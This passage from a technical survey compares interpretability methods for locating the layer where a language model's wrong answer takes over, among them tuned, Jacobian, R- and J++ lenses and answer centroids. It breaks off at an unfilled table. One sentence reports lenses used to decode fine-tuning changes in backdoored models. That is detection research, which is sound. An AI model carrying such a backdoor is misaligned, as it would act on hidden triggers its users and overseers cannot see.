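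Gurnee and colleagues tested the objection more directly, on six kinds of prompt where the model needs an intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The tuned lens found fewer of these words than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens. It found almost none on two kinds of prompt, both of which had a full stop or a line break as the next token. Yet at every depth it was the best of the three at predicting the model's output. Barez and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing. The test scored whether a lens found the intermediate word, so it doesn't measure how many layers too early a tuned-lens crossing tends to be.

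Some evidence, however, suggests that the tuned lens doesn't always skip to the model's actual answer. When Belrose and colleagues gave small BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly labelled examples, the lens's readings were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the output. A lens that always skipped ahead would have been wrong from the start. But wrongly labelled examples are presumably rare in the training text, so a forecast of what *usually* follows would also begin with the right answer.

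Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens against activation patching. They copied the state at the answer position of a sentiment question into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. From a certain depth onward, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. They compared this depth with the first layer at which the lens's top readings were all valid options. The two depths matched well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the lens showed the change later than patching did, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked near the top.

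This is good evidence that the readings track something real in the model. But patching also measures what a state leads to once the remaining layers have run. A state could contain the instruction "answer with a sentiment" well before any layer had computed which sentiment, and patching it in would still change the type of answer.

For error tracing, a tuned-lens crossing is best read as the depth from which the wrong answer is *predictable*. The layer that produces the error may come later. The logit lens often detects an answer too late, because it misses the answer until the encoding resembles the final layer's. If the two lenses put the crossing at about the same depth, their agreement is some reassurance, though both could be wrong for the same reason. If the tuned lens puts it at 40% of the network's depth and the logit lens at 75%, the error could arise anywhere in that range, based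 on the readings alone.

### Early readings that barely depend on the prompt

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing. When they removed the learned vector b, the lens's readings there became nearly identical to the logit lens's. Its advantage in predicting the output therefore came from adding the same vector to every state, whatever the prompt.

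A fixed vector can rank "baseball" above "basketball" by itself, so comparing the same two tokens on unrelated prompts is as necessary with the tuned lens as with the logit lens.

This weakens two further arguments from Gupta and colleagues that the common words in early tuned-lens readings are the model's own guesses. First, the average probability that the lens gives to common tokens in early layers matches the final output. But a lens that ignored the prompt could also match those averages, and its top reading would always be a common word. Second, they trained the maps for all layers with the same loss, yet common words dominate only in the early ones. But a lens would have the least context to work with in early layers, so it would be most likely to fall back on word frequency there.

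### Little gain on images and yes/no questions

A tuned lens doesn't always improve on the logit lens, even by the logit lens's own standard. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual tokens, the vectors that represent patches of an image inside a language model. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small trained network converts that vector into a form the language model can process. For each patch, GPT-5 judged whether any of a lens's top five words described the patch or something related to it. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.

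Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses for four pairings of a language model with a vision encoder. The table shows the average share of visual tokens with a relevant word, across layers:

| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | +1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2 7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | −3.4 |
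| OLMo 7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | −9.1 |

The states did contain relevant information. When Krojer and colleagues compared them with states from a large collection of image captions, they found a relevant word for 62% to 77% of the tokens in the same pairings.

OLMo with CLIP, where the logit lens had worked best, had the largest loss. The tuned lens helped in the early layers, but at layers 24 to 31 it scored 31 to 44 points below the logit lens. This is odd, because the two lenses should nearly agree close to the output. The tuned lens's maps started identical to the logit lens, and the training penalised large weights to keep them near that starting point.

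Limited training data may be part of the reason. Krojer and colleagues used about 1.15 million visual tokens, compared with the 65 million text tokens in the usual recipe. The target may also be wrong for this purpose. The lens learns to predict the model's output at an image patch, but these models were trained only to produce a good caption afterwards, not a useful prediction at the patch. A lens could therefore get better at matching that output while getting worse at describing the patch.

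*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of 100 yes/no questions with tuned lenses trained on the same dataset. Here too, the results did not appear to change much, but the check was exploratory and used a single training run and only some of the layers.

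## The Jacobian lens and its first replications

The tuned lens can show an answer too early because it is trained to predict the final output. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens applies one matrix per layer, but each matrix comes from measuring how small changes in that layer's state affect the final states.

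### Building the matrix

If one number in the state after layer ℓ at position t changes by a tiny amount, the final state at t will change slightly when the rest of the model runs. The final states at later positions may also change, because attention heads can carry the change forward. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final state per unit of change in one number of the state after layer ℓ.

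Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or comes after it:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read a state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then decodes it in the usual way:

z(ℓ) = U · Norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a change in a middle state reaches the output unaltered.

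In one version of the two-number network, a later layer swaps the two numbers. An early state that holds "right" is then (0.2, 1.0), and the logit lens gives it a margin of −0.8. The Jacobian of a swap is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which turns (0.2, 1.0) into (1.0, 0.2). The Jacobian lens therefore gives the correct margin, +0.8.

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens misses a constant shift added by the later layers. If those layers add the same vector to every state, the Jacobian is still the identity, because adding a constant doesn't affect how the output responds to a small change. The tuned lens can correct such a shift with its learned vector b.

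The computation needed to build the lens depends mainly on the number of passages. Each passage needs one backward pass, the procedure that computes sensitivities during training, for every number in the state. But Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens built from only ten passages beat the two older lenses at finding intermediate steps. For a model with states of 4,096 numbers, ten passages require about 41,000 backward passes on short texts.

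### Why one prompt is not enough

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses that word in that prompt. In the two-number version of the Mars question, where the first number stands for "Mars" and the second for "red", a small increase in "Mars" raises "red". The Jacobian therefore sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a lens built from this prompt alone would show the answer, "red", where the model represents "Mars".

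On most other text, a push towards "Mars" just makes the model more likely to say "Mars". If the conversion happens on one prompt in ten, the average Jacobian sends (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), and the lens ranks "Mars" first. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, their invited response to the paper.

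The tuned lens also learns from many prompts, but it learns correlations. Suppose two features nearly always occur together in ordinary text, and only the second makes the model output "basketball". The tuned lens can use either one to predict that word. The Jacobian measures the effect of changing each feature by itself, so it picks up only the second.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that a tiny change doesn't set off new steps in the later layers, so the lens mostly shows what the state already contains. This is true only on average. On the Mars prompt, the conversion is already under way, and the derivative includes it.

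### Words the model could say

A high score means that the state, in an average context, would make the model more likely to say the word now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the readings as what the model could talk about if asked. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against treating the scores as a prediction of the next token. "Later" probably means soon, because Yan, Ding and colleagues, in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), analysed the matrix mathematically and concluded that its readings break down into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon.

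All this weakens any claim about when an answer went wrong. A high-ranking "baseball" may only be a retrieved fact about Jordan, who also played minor-league baseball. Even if the model answers "baseball", the crossing layer shows when the wrong word became easier for the model to say than the right one, and the model may have settled on its answer later.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how far a lens reading can be from the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high in the lens reading whether the model had to continue the text, spot a sentence in another language, name the language or use it to answer a question. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model by exchanging the amounts of the two tokens' directions in its state. A token's direction at layer ℓ is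 its row in the matrix U · J(ℓ).

After the swap, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The same word in the readings can be essential to the answer in one task and irrelevant in another.

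### Which step failed?

The Jacobian lens is more useful when an answer depends on an intermediate step. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tested it on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. Words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25.

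Suppose a model says an animal has six legs when the correct answer is eight. If the middle layers show "ant", the model probably misidentified the animal. If they show "spider", it more likely retrieved the wrong number. The margin between "eight" and "six" can't distinguish these cases.

Interventions support this use. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the intermediate step with another of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

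Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number. The earlier effect is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contains some of "eight" and the swap changes the answer directly.

### How it compares with the older lenses

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on six kinds of prompt with an unspoken intermediate word, and it beat both older lenses on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and substantial on the other four kinds, which included misspelled words, arithmetic and rhyming couplets.

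They also erased each lens's direction for the intermediate word. On two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing either older lens's direction. Its swaps also changed the answer more often in all three Claude models. These results are better evidence than the rankings because they show that the lens finds directions that affect the model's answers.

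However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its readings were further from the final output than those of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they designed the lens to show what the model is working with. But a simple error trace is meant to show which of two outputs is ahead, and the Jacobian lens has no clear advantage for that. Its better results on intermediate words don't show that its margin between "basketball" and "baseball" is any more accurate.

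### The last layers and long words

In Sonnet 4.5, the readings switch to the next token at about 92% of the network's depth. When the model copied a sentence about a painting while thinking about citrus fruit, "orange" ranked first at many layers, but in the last few layers the readings switched to the rest of "crookedly", the word the model was writing.

This switch can look like a late error. Suppose "basketball" leads until 90% of depth, and "baseball" leads from there to the output. The last layers may have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, or the model may have already computed "baseball" as its answer while "basketball" was still prominent in the material it was working with, and the lens only began to show the output at that depth. The second explanation would be more likely if the logit lens put "baseball" ahead well before then.

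The lens can also identify only concepts that are single tokens. Barez and colleagues point out that the older lenses have the same limit. The Jacobian lens has no direction for "New Orleans", and many models split numbers into digits, so even an intermediate value such as 22 may have no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases, but the standard lens doesn't include them.

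Some concepts may be hard for the lens to find even when they have a token. According to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. If the model stores the right answer in a form that only one specialised circuit uses, the lens could miss it and rank a more widely used wrong answer above it.

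### A replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Nanda and two junior colleagues built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 passages and replicated the paper's core claims. The replication matters because the main experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect.

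The replication also found that, on some Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate step was about as effective as swapping the answer. In Claude, the gap between the two was the main evidence that the intermediate step comes first. The review doesn't treat this difference as a serious problem, but it means the order of the steps needs checking in each new model.

The review concludes that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens gives better access to it than the logit lens. But it predicts many false positives and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Someone tracing an error would therefore use the lens to choose which words and layers to test.

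Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the states away from these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. This new finding is preliminary. An English vocabulary might have hidden it, since the same phrase would take several tokens.

### A failure on GPT-2

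The forum post that measured GPT-2's bias towards common words was mainly an attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens, and it reported a clear failure. On 60 prompts, the post compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium.

A programming error is unlikely. With J set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage, which often have unusually large states, improved the typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

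This result conflicts with the original paper less than it seems to, because the Jacobian lens also came last at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The post's second test is stronger evidence against the Jacobian lens. It scored both lenses on tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens might be expected to win because it is built to include future words. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens typically gave those tokens a probability thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 Medium, its disadvantage grew for tokens further ahead.

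Neither test checked for an unspoken intermediate step, so the paper's central claim remains untested on GPT-2. Small size alone may not prevent the lens from finding such a step. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, ran this kind of test on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using a French prompt that asked which season follows summer. Around layers 16 and 17, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower. This result comes from only one prompt.

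The usual recipe can also fail on models that pass the state through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied two such models and found that the lens gave unusable readings on both when its target was the state after the last pass. Changing the target fixed the problem, and interventions along the new lens's directions altered the models' answers as expected.

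### Are the early layers empty?

Gurnee and colleagues left two explanations open for the noisy readings in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. The states there may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content and the lens fails to find it.

One of their experiments suggests that something changes in the model itself at about that depth. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured, without using the lens, which country each later state resembled more. In early layers the state followed the blend smoothly, but from about 38% of depth it jumped to one country or the other. However, a state that hasn't settled on one country could still contain readable information about both.

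*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives direct evidence that the lens is part of the problem. The post keeps the method but simplifies the backward pass, so errors build up less over many layers. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, as direct logit attribution does. It also holds part of each MLP's nonlinear response fixed.

The R-lens showed intermediate concepts many layers earlier than the Jacobian lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" from layer 2 with the R-lens and from layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. On the Jordan prompt, "basketball" appeared at the name from layer 4 instead of layer 20, so anyone using the Jacobian lens to find when the model retrieved the sport would have placed it 16 layers too late.

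An early "Japan" might only reflect an association with the word "sushi". To check whether the R-lens's directions matter, the post erased them in the first half of the network on 30 two-step questions. In all but two smaller models, this reduced accuracy much more than erasing the Jacobian lens's directions did. The R-lens was no better at finding intermediate words in the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). The layer where a word first appears therefore depends on the lens as well as the model, so a word's absence from an early layer is weak evidence that the model hasn't retrieved it.

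### The J++ lens

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, one of the original paper's authors, combined this modified backward pass with a different way of averaging. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, their J++ lens first sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters of similar states. It averages the Jacobians within each cluster and then combines the eight averages using fitted weights:

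J++(ℓ) = w(1) · J(ℓ, 1) + … + w(8) · J(ℓ, 8)

The J++ lens gives small or even negative weights to clusters that produce incoherent words, whereas an ordinary average would weight each cluster by its share of the positions. The lens still uses a single matrix per layer, so reading a state takes the same amount of computation as before.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens gave better readings than the original Jacobian lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* independently tested both on Qwen3.5-4B, using them to decode the weight changes from fine-tuning in backdoored models. The Jacobian lens tended to bring up the same unrelated words in many layers, and the J++ lens largely avoided this. The result is encouraging, but decoding weight changes is a different task from following one answer through the layers.

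The improvement brings back some of the risk of a trained readout. The weights are fitted to make the lens show known intermediate steps, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. With only eight weights per layer, the lens is far less able to learn answers of its own than a tuned lens with millions of parameters. But the fitting uses only questions that the model answers correctly, so it gives no direct evidence that the lens is accurate when the model answers wrongly.

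## Measuring how close a state lies to each answer

Researchers can pick a reference vector for each answer on a short list of candidates and measure which vector the state is closest to after each layer, whereas a lens ranks the whole vocabulary. The reference vector can be the one the model stores for the answer's token, or the average of the model's states on other questions to which it gave that answer.

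### Similarity to the answer's token

For a token's vector, the usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(h, u) = (h · u) / (‖h‖ · ‖u‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token's input embedding and its row in the unembedding matrix. Many newer models use two separate vectors, and only the unembedding row directly affects the output.

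Cosine similarity to that row works much like the logit lens. With RMSNorm, the main difference is that it also divides by the length of the token's row. Both methods rely on the same assumption about encoding, so cosine similarity can fail in the same way. In the two-number network where an early layer stores "right" as (0.2, 1.0), that state has a similarity of 0.20 to the right token's row and 0.98 to the wrong token's.

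Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) tracked this similarity while GPT-2 XL supplied the last word of 330 English idioms, in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*. The state moved closer to the embedding of the word the model was about to output, whether that word was right or wrong. A rising similarity therefore shows only that an answer is forming, not whether it is right. The final probability of the chosen word separated right completions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

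Similarity to the *correct* answer can be uninformative too. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B solve competition maths problems. After each reasoning step, Guo used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to compare the average token vector of the text so far with that of the correct answer. The similarity generally rose during the reasoning, but it barely separated chains that ended in the right answer from those that didn't. This comparison runs across written steps, not layers, and an average over a long text could easily hide one wrong number. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had more success with distances between successive steps, which need no reference answer.

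The position in the text where the state is read also matters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired right and wrong answers that end in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and the same sentence with Jack Nicholson. At the last word, the final-layer states of Llama 3.1 8B had an average similarity of 0.869, though this is hard to judge by itself because unrelated states can also be very similar. Reading the state at the end of the prompt avoids the effect of shared wording, because the model hasn't written any of the answer yet.

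### Why a few large numbers can dominate

Cosine similarity measures angles from zero, so a large shared average makes all states look alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes this problem in language models. Suppose that states have three numbers and the first is always 100. If the state for "basketball" is (100, 1, 0) and the state for "baseball" is (100, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.9999. Subtracting the average state is called centring. Here the average is (100, 0.5, 0.5), so the centred states are (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and their similarity is −1.

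Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an extreme case in the last layer of GPT-2, where random pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.885 and three of the state's 768 dimensions contributed 97% of it. Those three also largely determined which pairs looked most alike, since similarities computed from the other 765 dimensions explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions.

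Centring isn't enough if the large number also varies. Suppose a question's state is (92, 1, 0), and the references are (101, 1, 0) for "basketball" and (99, 0, 1) for "baseball". The last two numbers match "basketball" exactly, but the state is closer to "baseball" in straight-line distance, at 7.1 compared with 9.0. If the standard deviation is 10 for the first number and 0.5 for each of the others, dividing each number by its standard deviation changes the distances to 0.9 for "basketball" and 2.9 for "baseball", so "basketball" is closer.

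This is standardisation, which Timkey and van Schijndel recommend. *Ablating Archetypes* objects that it treats the state's individual numbers as special, when the choice of axes in the residual stream is arbitrary. Whitening avoids this. It first finds the principal components of the states, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the states vary along them. It then rescales the state along each component v(i) by the standard deviation s(i) in that direction:

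w(i) = v(i) · (h − average state) / s(i)

The problem persists in newer models. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text cut the share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share was still 99.7% without that token. These figures combine many token positions, so the share at the last token of a prompt could be lower, but using a raw distance is still risky.

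Such a direction can be essential to the model yet carry little information about the answer. When Delisle and Tan replaced the state's component along it with a single average in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each token position instead, the loss didn't change. A weakness of whitening is that it gives a direction with little variation as much weight as any other, even if the model barely uses it.

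### From token vectors to average states

Researchers can compute a new average state at every layer, so this method needs no assumption about how the model stores an answer. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) show why this helps. They studied seven Llama and Gemma models on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. At each layer, they measured how well a trained classifier could separate the states by correct label, and whether states with different labels differed along the direction that the unembedding matrix uses to tell those labels apart.

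When the prompt included worked examples, separation rose in the early layers and then levelled off, and the match with the output direction improved only after that. Without examples, the states were almost as separable, despite an 80% gap in accuracy. The information lay in directions that the output didn't use, so comparing a state with an average state could detect it even though comparing it with a token's vector would not.

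In the same result, the classifier separated states by the *correct* label even on questions the model got wrong. For error tracing, the references must therefore come from the model's own answers if they are to show which answer it is heading for.

Two earlier studies instead compared true answers with false ones. In *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*, Goloviznina and Kotelnikov (2024) fed three 7-billion-parameter models five true and five false answers to each of 200 questions. Answers were more similar to others in their own group than to those in the other group, and the gap was usually largest at layers 12 to 16 of 32. In Llama 2 7B, the average similarity was 0.82 among true answers, 0.78 among false ones and 0.73 between the groups.

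These gaps are weak evidence. Many answers in a group were rewordings of one another, so their similarity may reflect wording. The averages also appear to include each answer's similarity to itself, which is always 1. In a group of five, including it would raise an average of 0.73 to 0.79.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Mir (2025) trained small networks to bring a model's states for a true statement close to an embedding of the statement's text, and to push its states for a false statement away. The resulting similarity separated true statements from false ones at every layer, including the first, and the full method reached an AUROC of 0.96. The first layer has barely begun to combine the words, so the separation there more likely comes from differences in phrasing than from the model recalling a fact. A measure that separates the two groups from the first layer can't locate the layer where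 an error begins.

### Answer centroids

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, built references from the models' own answers. The study used 2,256 facts from Wikidata with 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. A country could be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Rana asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 1B about each fact in up to three wordings, and recorded the state after every layer at the last position of the prompt.

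An answer centroid is the average state, at one layer, of all questions to which the model gave the same answer:

c(a) = average of h(q) over all questions q that the model answered with a

If the model wrongly answers "Chile", that question counts towards the centroid for Chile. Rana computed the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and tested them on the other half. For each test question, the reading is the answer whose centroid lies closest after whitening, among answers of the same kind:

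reading = the answer a with the smallest ‖W(h) − W(c(a))‖

Here W is a whitening that keeps the 128 largest principal components. Readability is the share of test questions for which the reading matches the answer the model went on to give. A random guess would match about 4% of the time for countries and 10% for sports.

In all four models, readability jumped within a single layer. Rana calls this the onset layer and defines it as the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak.

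| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Relative depth | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

The onset in Llama 3.1 8B comes about five layers earlier than the layer where Gupta and colleagues, using a tuned lens on the similar Llama 3 8B, first found correct one-word facts ranked top. Part of the difference must come from the task, since picking one of 24 countries is easier than ranking a word above the entire vocabulary.

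Readability can jump even when the states drift smoothly, because the reading is all-or-nothing and many states may become closest to the right centroid at about the same layer. Rana checked for this using tightness, the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre divided by the average squared distance of questions from their own centroid. Tightness is computed from the raw states, without whitening. It rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. The steps into and out of the onset layer accounted for 16% to 32% of the rise on a log scale, compared with the 5% to 13% expected from an even rise, so tightness did increase disproportionately around the onset. It then kept rising for about ten layers.

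### What the centroids encode

Two controls show how readable an answer could be without the model retrieving anything. When Rana shuffled the answers among questions of the same kind, readability was 6% to 8%. When a vector computed only from the question's spelling replaced the state, readability was 11% to 18%, presumably because some names suggest a country. Just before the onset, readability was already about 30%, well above both controls. The model may associate a name with a region before it retrieves the fact.

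A centroid could also reflect the type of question or the word that the model is about to write. Rana tested these possibilities at 90% of depth, where the standard readability in Llama 3.1 8B was 94%:

- Centroids built from one type of question, such as citizenship, still gave 91% on the other types.
- Centroids built from plainly worded questions gave 94% on rewordings.
- After Rana removed the unembedding directions of all 62 answer names from every state, readability was still 94%.

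The last result means that a centroid contains more than the direction the logit lens measures. It doesn't show that the centroid represents the country itself, because the model could store a plan to write "Argentina" in some other direction. Rana acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish a representation of the country from a plan to write its name.

Like the tuned lens, centroids can show an answer before the model has reached it, because both are built from the model's final answers. If most questions answered "red" were about Mars, a state that held only "Mars" would lie near the centroid for "red". Mixing questions about people, towns and films reduces this risk, since such questions share little except the answer.

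Rana also grouped the questions by their true answers instead of the answers the models gave. The centroids of these groups identified the true answer for 61% to 75% of test questions. That is higher than the models' accuracy of 48% to 67%, so some states may carry traces of the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. However, the two ranges cover somewhat different sets of questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

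### Moving a state to the right answer

To test whether the model uses the position of a state, Rana took 121 to 233 wrongly answered questions per model and shifted each state from the given answer's centroid towards the right one's:

h′ = h + c(right) − c(given)

The rest of the model then ran as usual. At 90% of depth, this move corrected 97% of wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 94% in Qwen2.5 7B and 83% in Llama 3.2 1B. Moving the state by the same distance in a random direction changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases, but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. Moving the state towards a randomly chosen third answer also produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases.

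Before the onset, the moves corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. These moves were much smaller than later ones, because the centroids lie closer together in early layers. At 20% of depth, a move was 3% to 5% of the state's length, compared with 42% to 49% at 90% of depth. So Rana enlarged the early moves in Llama 3.2 1B. At the onset layer, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers. Before the onset, a move of 44% of the state's length corrected at most 4% of wrong answers, no better than a random move of that size.

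The late successes are limited evidence that the centroids matter in the model's computation, because a large move near the output could write the answer almost directly, as copying a late state does in activation patching. The contrast between results before and after the onset is better evidence.

Even so, the failure of early moves doesn't show that the error begins at the onset. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at that layer and overwrite whatever was there, but hasn't tested this. If the model retrieved the wrong country several layers earlier, at the person's name, early moves at the last position would still fail.

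### Near misses

Some wrong answers are near misses, meaning the model gets the open question wrong but picks the right option in multiple choice. Rana required the right choice in at least three of four orderings of the options. By this standard, near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models and 6% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest are gaps, where the model probably doesn't know the fact.

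Near misses and gaps already differ at the onset layer. Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the state. The right answer's median rank was 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for gaps. This rank separated near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the model's final output did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82. The model's confidence in its reply reached only 0.49 to 0.66, but it is the only one of the three scores that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The 0.82 for Llama 3.2 1B is based on few near misses.

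For error tracing, the most interesting cases are near misses where the state at the onset is closest to the right answer's centroid, but the model gives another answer. The wrong answer may have overtaken the right one in later layers. Some of these cases will be misreadings, because the reading at the onset matches the model's reply for only 67% to 83% of questions.

### What centroids add to a lens, and what they cost

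Unlike a lens reading at the last position, centroids can tell New York from New Orleans even when both names begin with the same token. A separate set of centroids at each layer also allows for representational drift, without training a readout to imitate the output. To follow one error, researchers could replace the usual margin with a difference in distance:

gap(ℓ) = ‖W(h) − W(c(wrong))‖ − ‖W(h) − W(c(right))‖

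A positive gap means the state lies closer to the right answer. Rana's onset layer describes a whole set of questions, and the gap for any one of them could change sign earlier or later.

This method requires researchers to choose the candidate answers in advance and find many questions that the model answers with each one. Rana's minimum was five questions about at least three subjects, and the whole study used 15,603 prompts per model. The nearest centroid always belongs to one of the chosen candidates, even when the state holds a different answer. An intermediate step such as "spider" won't appear unless someone has built a centroid for it, whereas the Jacobian lens can show such a word without anyone specifying it beforehand. Open-ended answers have no fixed set of centroids.

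The evidence so far covers short factual questions and models of up to 9 billion parameters. It is weakest for sports, the one kind of answer that isn't a name. Readability for sports rose by only 7 to 19 percentage points at the onset, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds, and at 90% of the network's depth it was 63% to 90%, compared with 89% to 94%. Sports had the fewest candidates and only one type of question, so Rana couldn't tell whether the kind of word or the smaller set was responsible for the weaker result. On the Jordan prompt, a centroid reading of "baseball" would therefore deserve less trust than a reading of the wrong country on a citizenship question.

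## Choosing the layer at which the wrong answer takes over

A lens or a set of centroids gives one reading per layer. Researchers also need a rule for choosing the layer where the answer went wrong, and different rules can yield different layers from the same readings.

### One trajectory, seven rules

Suppose a model with ten layers answers "baseball" on the Jordan prompt. These invented margins are positive where "basketball" leads and negative where "baseball" leads:

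| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
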